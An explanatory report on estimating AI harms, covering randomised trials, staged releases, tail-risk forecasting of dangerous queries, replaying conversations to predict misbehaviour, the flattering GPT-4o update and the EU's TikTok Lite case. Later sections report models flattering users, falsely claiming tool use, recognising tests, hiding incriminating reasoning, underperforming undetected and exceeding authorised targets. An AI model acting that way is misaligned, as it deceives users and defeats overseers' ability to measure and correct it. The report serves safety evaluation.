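The trial also shows why researchers should count everyone they randomised. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that chance could explain. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was statistically significant. But people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep coming, so those who persisted with AI may have differed from those who persisted without it. The comparison that includes everyone is therefore safer.

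Models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. They may have helped novices so little because novices did not know what to ask or did not notice when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more were not significantly more successful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because later models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. The result is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices an enormous advantage, but poor evidence on whether they gave a smaller one.

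### A month of conversation

OpenAI's study of loneliness with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was also a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial used GPT-4o, which was already public. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or the user's choice).

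Across the nine groups, people became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with others. The researchers couldn't say whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. Holidays or the time of year might have been responsible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do something that didn't involve AI.

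Fang and colleagues could compare the nine groups. People assigned to personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. These effects faded among people who talked for longer.

Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial's best-known result, that heavy users fared worst, does not come from the randomised part. People averaged about five minutes a day, but one person averaged nearly 28. A trial could test whether heavy use causes harm by randomly assigning people to talk for either five minutes or an hour a day, if enough of them kept to their assigned time.

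Among people who talked for the same length of time, those using voice were less lonely than those using text. But voice also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day instead of four. Suppose that voice lowers a loneliness score by 0.04 points when talking time is equal, but also makes people talk for one more minute, and that each extra minute raises the score by 0.03. Switching someone from text to voice would then lower the score by only 0.01. Adjusting for time leaves out the effect voice has by making people talk for longer, and it also weakens the protection that randomisation gives against confounding.

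The trial behind *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* came closer to testing a design before release. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford started with Llama 3.1, a public model from Meta. They altered its internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

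The warmer versions made people more attached, as described earlier, but didn't make them feel better overall. The difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That interval would rule out an effect as large as the 0.085 found when Facebook reached American colleges. But the experiment compared one kind of chatbot with another over a single month, so it doesn't show what would have happened without a chatbot.

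The researchers also looked for people who came to want the conversations more while liking them less, a possible early sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, or about 4 extra people in every 100. Epidemiologists call the figure of 23 the number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk. For people who had both a warm version and personal conversations, it was 11, or about 9 extra in every 100.

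About 23% of all participants showed this pattern, and about 25% would have if their liking and wanting had each drifted up or down at random, so the pattern is not a diagnosis. The evidence comes from the difference between the randomised groups. For warmth alone, that evidence is fairly weak, because a difference that large would arise about once in 40 trials even if warmth had no effect.

### Persuasion that fades

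To estimate how much AI might sway an election, it helps to know whether AI persuades people better than existing campaigners do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments used commercial models that were already available, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

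In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers worked hard to give the humans a fair chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, helped choose the policies, were paid to prepare, and could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

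| Human persuaders | Average effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters mainly by supplying more information. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims also persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were true.

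In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Most of these effects had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Anyone who assumed the first effect would last would have overestimated AI's later effect on policy views almost sevenfold.

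The immediate effect still matters if the conversation happens the day before a vote. People may also talk to AI about politics many times, and we don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments to test this.

### From volunteers to the public

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, places, times and models. Randomisation doesn't guarantee external validity. It makes the two groups in a trial similar to each other, but both may still differ from the public.

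Suppose a chatbot makes 10% of vulnerable people withdraw from their friends and has no effect on anyone else. If 5% of the public are vulnerable, it harms 5 people in every 1,000. If vulnerable people rarely volunteer and make up only 1% of a trial, the trial will find harm to 1 in 1,000, which is correct for its participants but too low for the public. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that their persuasion results may instead be too high, because their participants were paid to sit through a long political conversation that many people would abandon.

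Short trials can overstate some effects and miss others. In the British relationship trial, people at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. An increased wish for AI companionship appeared after a month of conversations but not after a single one.

Participants drop out of longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a non-randomised survey of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, only 439 of whom answered again about a year later. If 10% of those 439 were dependent on a chatbot, the share of the original group could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the missing people were dependent, to 67%, if all of them were. In the four-week British trial, 89% of people finished, so the same calculation would give a range of 9% to 20%. Statistical corrections can narrow these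 ranges, but they require assumptions about the people who left.

Trials also tend to measure a proxy, an outcome that stands in for the harm because it is quicker or easier to observe. For example, they use a rating of sadness when a conversation ends as a proxy for dependence, and a £1 donation as a proxy for costlier decisions. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. This shows that the AI influenced them, but whether the influence was harmful depends on the advice and on what they would otherwise have done.

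By the time researchers publish, the model they tested is often out of date. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and their paper appeared in February 2026. OpenAI planned to switch off GPT-4o, the model in Fang and colleagues' trial, that same month. The relationship trial used Llama 3.1, which was already far smaller than the leading models at the time. An explanation for an effect can still apply to a new model, even if the size of the effect does not. If AI persuades by supplying many claims quickly, newer models that do the same should also be persuasive, and a short trial could test this.

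The most serious harms are the hardest to test, because researchers can't ethically cause them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could get people to give to a children's charity, not whether it could get them to hand their savings to a fraudster. The relationship trial had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring, and its conversations were short. These precautions protected participants but made the trial less like talking to a chatbot alone for hours every night.

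### More code but little more software

Even a correct result about individuals may say little about what eventually reaches society. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This wasn't a randomised trial. The researchers compared each developer who started using AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI coding tools at successive stages of making software:

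| What they counted | Amount with AI, compared with 1 without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

A trial that measured only how much code people wrote would therefore have greatly overestimated the increase in finished software. The gains may shrink further after release. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps. Their data included limited information about quality and left out software that companies make for internal use.

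Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what 0.25 implies:

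$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is finished software, $A$ is the code written with AI and $H$ is the human work that follows, and all three start at 1. If $A$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays the same, $Y$ rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise $Y$ only to 1.26.

Similar bottlenecks can limit harms. An AI system might triple the number of false articles a propagandist writes without tripling the number people read. But a later stage can also magnify an effect, as in the earlier model of a rumour, where a small change in people's willingness to share decided whether the rumour spread. Researchers have to measure the later stages as well to find out which happens.

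### Releasing a system by lottery

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to growing groups of users and checks for problems before each expansion. Developers often start with paying users or those who signed up first. If they chose users by lottery instead, each stage would also be a randomised trial.

Suppose that two million people are waiting for a new companion chatbot. The company randomly picks 20,000 to start now and another 20,000 to serve as a comparison group, who agree to wait and answer the same surveys. Before anyone starts, it publishes its main outcome, which is whether people see a friend in a normal week, and the largest increase in isolation it will accept, which is 1 percentage point. After three months it will expand if the whole 95% confidence interval is below that limit, and stop if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise it will keep the group the same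 size and collect more data. If 9% of the comparison group are isolated, the rule works like this:

| Extra isolation among early users | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | −0.4 to 0.8 | Expand |
| 0.7 points | 0.1 to 1.3 | Wait for more data |
| 1.8 points | 1.2 to 2.4 | Stop and change the chatbot |

The company has to choose the outcome in advance because otherwise it could pick whichever one looks best. If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, it should still expect one to look significant at the usual 5% level. Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. A company that checks five times as the data come in and acts the first time a difference seems significant has about a 14% chance of acting on a difference that isn't real, instead of 5%. Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the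 early checks.

Publishing the rule also makes it harder for managers to reinterpret bad results when a launch date is close. An outside body could enforce the rule. It could also set the limit, because deciding how much extra isolation is acceptable is a judgement about values, and the company has an interest in the answer.

People in the comparison group could use a competitor's chatbot. If half of them did, and it had the same effect, the 1.8-point difference in the last row would shrink to 0.9 points. The company would then wait for more data instead of stopping, even though its product was just as harmful. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on their participants' devices, but 4 of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported occasionally using AI. A company can't block its rivals' products, but it can ask people what they used.

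To detect spillovers, the company could randomise whole schools or towns instead of individuals. The estimate would be less precise, because people in the same school tend to resemble each other. If a group consists of 40 schools with 500 students each, and 2% of the variation in the outcome is between schools, its 20,000 students provide only about as much information as 1,800 people chosen separately. The margin of error would grow from about 0.6 points to about 1.9, which is too wide to test a 1-point limit.

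### GPT-2 and drug trials

The best-known staged release of an AI model is that of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually coherent text for its time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and abuse. OpenAI therefore released the smallest of four versions first and the others over the next nine months.

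The stages of GPT-2's release differed in the size of the model, and everyone could download each version as soon as it came out, so there was no comparison group. Solaiman and colleagues instead watched public forums for signs of misuse and gave four outside organisations early access to study the risks. They found people talking about misuse but little sign of anyone carrying it out. As they acknowledged, skilled groups such as governments are much harder to observe. The delay gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, but it couldn't show how GPT-2 affected the amount of false news people saw.

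Withholding the full model can also make it harder for independent researchers to evaluate, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. OpenAI didn't fully control the timing either. Before the nine-month staged release of GPT-2 was over, outsiders had built their own versions, and one group had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends first giving a small group of users access through the developer's own servers, where the developer can update the system or shut it down with little disruption. The model can still leak during this stage. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion this way before letting people download it, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the hosted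 release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Drug trials are a better model for learning about effects. A drug company usually tests a drug on a few dozen people to look for obvious dangers, moves on to perhaps a few hundred, and then runs randomised trials with hundreds or thousands. A regulator reviews the results before the company can sell the drug, and monitoring continues afterwards. In a staged AI release, the developer usually decides for itself whether to continue.

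The comparison with drugs has limits. A pill's ingredients stay the same during its trials, but developers may update a model between stages, and the earlier results would then be for a different product. A company would have to keep the model fixed during each stage and repeat some tests after a major change. Drugs also act mainly on the people who take them, whereas a chatbot that writes students' essays affects their teachers and classmates too.

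*From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes borrowing from drug trials by testing AI first with the groups it is likely to affect most, instead of giving everyone access at once. This would reveal some harms sooner than testing it with a sample of the general public. But the paper points out that researchers would still decide which communities take part, and on what terms.

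### What a staged release can miss

A three-month stage can't detect a harm that takes three years to appear, and METR's trials suggest that many people would refuse to go without AI for that long. Stages that follow each other quickly are especially risky because millions of other people may already have the product by the time the first users show signs of harm.

An early stage can miss rare harms too. If none of the 20,000 early users suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7,000. An early stage will also miss most equilibrium effects. Randomising whole towns would capture some local effects, but not how a national labour market adapts.

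Companies will also miss harms they didn't think to measure. Weidinger and colleagues suggest placing researchers inside the organisations that first adopt a system. Researchers doing such fieldwork in one police force found that an AI system was amplifying unfair discrimination. An observer in a school might notice that teachers have stopped setting essays, even if the company's surveys cover only loneliness. The company could then measure this in randomly chosen schools at a later stage of the release.

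In a staged release, the company learns about harm by letting some of it happen. In the last row of the table above, about 360 of the 20,000 early users would have become isolated because of the chatbot. Giving it to all two million people at once would have isolated about 36,000. The staged release is far better, but it still harms some early users, so the company should tell them before they join that it is testing for harm, let them leave at any time, and make sure they get help if they need it. A laboratory study with a few hundred closely monitored volunteers should come first, so that the lottery doesn't expose thousands of people to a danger that a much smaller trial would have revealed.

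## From small tests to millions of users

A staged release to thousands of people can miss a rare harm, and so can the tests developers run on a model's replies before any public release. A chatbot can pass thousands of tests and still give a bad reply many times a day after launch, because so many people are talking to it.

### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability $p$ in each conversation, independently of the others. It gets through one conversation safely with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is therefore

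$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this formula to 10,000 tests:

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it | Expected failures in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 |

A developer has to reason in the other direction, from a clean result to the highest failure rate that is still plausible. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-pn}$. That makes $pn$ about 3, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, and so

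$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when tests find no failures. If 10,000 tests produce none, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, 100 million conversations would produce about 30,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

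The rule works only if the tests resemble real use, but developers often choose difficult cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, states that error rates on its hardest conversations don't represent average use. Those rates will usually be too high. A clean result can make a model look safer than it is, because 10,000 tests about chemistry give no upper bound on how often the model flatters people.

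### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Recording each test as a simple pass or fail throws information away. If a model refuses a dangerous request, it might refuse it every time, or it might comply once in 500 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for every query in a test set. If $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output from $n$ queries is

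$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula, except that each query now has its own probability. Much of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective queries, and a small test set probably won't contain them. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore estimate how effective the worst queries in a much larger set would be.

They first convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

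$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed, and converting it back gives a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints $\log n - b$ in the first equation, but its own previous line gives a plus.)

In an invented test set of 1,000 queries, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a $10^{-5}$ chance of producing a bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. These figures give $a \approx -10.3$ and $b \approx -29.8$. Between the two, the exponent shrank by a fifth, from 5 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another fifth every time the number of queries grows tenfold:

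| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a bad output from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.56 | 1 in 360 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.05 | 1 in 110 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, a million queries would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 110 attempts.

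Jones and colleagues checked the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were much further off. Larger test sets helped. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

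A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they falsely reassure developers.

A tenfold error matters more when the forecast is small. If a developer expects 1,000 dangerous answers after launch, the true number may be only 100, but the developer should still fix the model. If the developer expects one, the true number could plausibly be zero or ten, so the forecast is little help.

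Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

The test queries and the "deployment" queries also came from the same source, whereas after a real release, attackers change their approach when one fails and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The researchers tested forecasts over at most about a thousandfold increase in queries. They think the line could extend much further, but nobody has checked the method over the millionfold increase from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones.

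The number of samples needed is another obstacle, since a developer may have to sample a query thousands of times to see one bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by sampling a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correcting for the difference between the two models. Suppose the unsafe version gives a bad answer once in 10 attempts, and each of those bad answers is 10,000 times less likely from the real model. In 1,000 samples, the unsafe version would give about 100 bad answers, each counting as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimate for the real model is 0.01 failures per 1,000 samples, or 1 in 100,000. A developer who sampled the real model 1,000 times would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

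### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers with an existing chatbot can also use its past conversations as a test set. OpenAI researchers first described this approach in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another language model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers measure real replies in the same way.

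They studied about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

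| Type of bad reply | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| False claims about using tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for false claims about tools was excellent. The rate rose threefold, which a forecast of no change would have missed. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast for emotional reliance was also poor, implying a slight fall when the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level.

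The correlation of 0.91 makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay did not clearly beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will change.

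Replay more clearly beat OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult conversations from the past. Across three releases, both methods could make predictions about 13 large changes. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them, and the usual tests did for 7.

The GPT-5.4 study was only partly a forecast made before release. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the launch, but improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April. They hadn't yet looked at the results, so they could not fit the new predictions to them. They made all their predictions for the earlier models after those models were released. The same automated grader judged the replies from before and after release, so a good match between forecasts and results doesn't show that the grader was right.

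Much of the error came from differences between OpenAI's simulation and the real product. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off. They estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. That is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change.

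The method can also reveal problems nobody had thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran an automated search for new misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, the search found it. One success with a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence, and OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

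Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. WildChat is therefore accurate enough for an outside auditor to tell common failures from rare ones. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, which old chat records rarely include.

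AI agents are harder to replay because they use tools, and an unreleased agent could delete real files during the test. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original records and code, its imitations were so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time. OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in that replay could still happen as often as about once in 18,000 tasks.

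### The flattering GPT-4o update

A behaviour can get through testing even when it is not rare. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The updated model praised people too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

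OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

Before launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company's safety tests focused on malicious users, and none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI decided to launch based on the test results, despite the testers' concerns.

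The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about a day.

More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped. If 70% of ratings for the old version were positive and 72% for the flattering one, 100,000 ratings of each would show a difference of 2 points, give or take 0.4. The company would be even more confident in launching the wrong model, because the test measures whether people like a reply, not whether it is good for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback.

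OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Replaying old conversations might well have caught the April update, since the flattery appeared in ordinary use, but only if someone had set the grader to check for it or the search for new misbehaviour had found it. Testers' impressions are hard to turn into a rate, but they were the best warning OpenAI had about this update.

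### Models that recognise tests

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but models can often distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether each record of its own work came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but 5.4% of those from real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

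A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts an estimate only if the model behaves differently as a result. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of some tests of whether models behave as intended.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Only 100 of 10,000 tests could then reveal the misbehaviour, and there is a 90% chance that none would. If none did, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 3 in 10,000, when it is really 10 in 10,000. The developer would expect at most 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations, but there would be about 100,000.

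Replay reduces this problem because it uses real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as in actual use. But this result is for one model, and later models may detect smaller differences.

The problem seems to have grown in 2026. Early in the year, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for developers, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted by Igor Ivanov, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted its tests could provide much evidence. The AI publication Transformer reports that Apollo reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, mentioned testing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

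The chain of thought, which researchers rely on to detect recognition and some kinds of deception, is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it, though OpenAI had pushed it to evade them. A fall in recorded misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it reveals less.

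At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Such a large fall is probably at least partly a real improvement, but the zero result has both weaknesses described here. If the test had 300 runs, the true rate could still be 1%, and it could be higher if Astra recognised that it was being tested. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

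### From bad replies to harmed people

Even a perfect forecast of how many bad replies a model will give would not predict harm, which also depends on who gets those replies and how they react. GPT-5.4's rate for encouraging emotional reliance, 32.1 per 100,000, means about 32,000 such replies in 100 million. They might go to 32,000 people who each get one and ignore it, or to 320 people who each get 100.

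Heavy users are also far more exposed. If every reply were equally likely to be harmful, someone who sent five messages a week would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one harmful reply in a year. Someone who sent 50 a day would have a 99.7% chance and would get about six on average. The real gap is probably wider, because people who confide in a chatbot give it more opportunities to encourage reliance.

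To estimate harm from bad replies, researchers need to know how many people see one, how many of them act on it or are changed by it, and how many would have come to the same harm anyway. If 32,000 people each get one bad reply, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 32 people are harmed, and a rate of 1 in 20 means 1,600 are. Replaying old conversations can't show which rate is right, because the users never see the new replies. Trials like those of companion chatbots can help, though they are usually too small to measure rare effects.

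The rate of bad replies also doesn't reflect how serious each one is. One usable set of instructions for a biological weapon could matter more than a million flattering remarks, even though most people who received the instructions would fail to carry them out. Some harms don't require any bad replies. A grader could find nothing wrong with any of a chatbot's replies while its user spends four hours a night talking to it instead of seeing friends.

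## Pre-release estimates in law and company practice

An estimate made before release can prevent harm only if someone has to consider it before deciding to launch. Two European Union laws now require some companies to assess certain risks before launch, but both leave gaps in covering slow social harms. Beyond what the law requires, developers choose which results can stop a release.

### The duty to assess risks before a launch

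The strictest rules in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children and people's mental well-being. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

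Companies have to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, so the assessment is a kind of advance estimate, though they don't have to give numbers. They are also the first to judge whether a new feature could have a critical impact. If a company decides that it couldn't, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, may be able to challenge that decision only after the launch.

In April 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking posts or inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. Lacourt (2024) explains in *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* that the Commission had received no risk assessment for the app. It feared that the rewards would encourage addictive behaviour, and doubted that TikTok was checking users' ages properly.

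| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April | The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to send its risk assessment |
| 22 April | With no assessment from TikTok, the Commission opened a formal case and said it intended to suspend the rewards |
| 24 April | TikTok agreed to suspend the rewards for 60 days and paused the app's launch in other EU countries |
| 5 August | The Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently legally binding |

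TikTok also promised not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), this was the first case the Commission closed under the Act, 105 days after opening it.

The missing assessment was enough for the Commission to open a case, without proof that the rewards had made anyone addicted. TikTok risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover if it failed to reply in time (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok subject to second DSA investigation over Lite app, faces suspension*). The threat of suspension probably mattered more, since TikTok gave way on the day its defence was due. The rewards were also only a few weeks old, so they were easy to withdraw.

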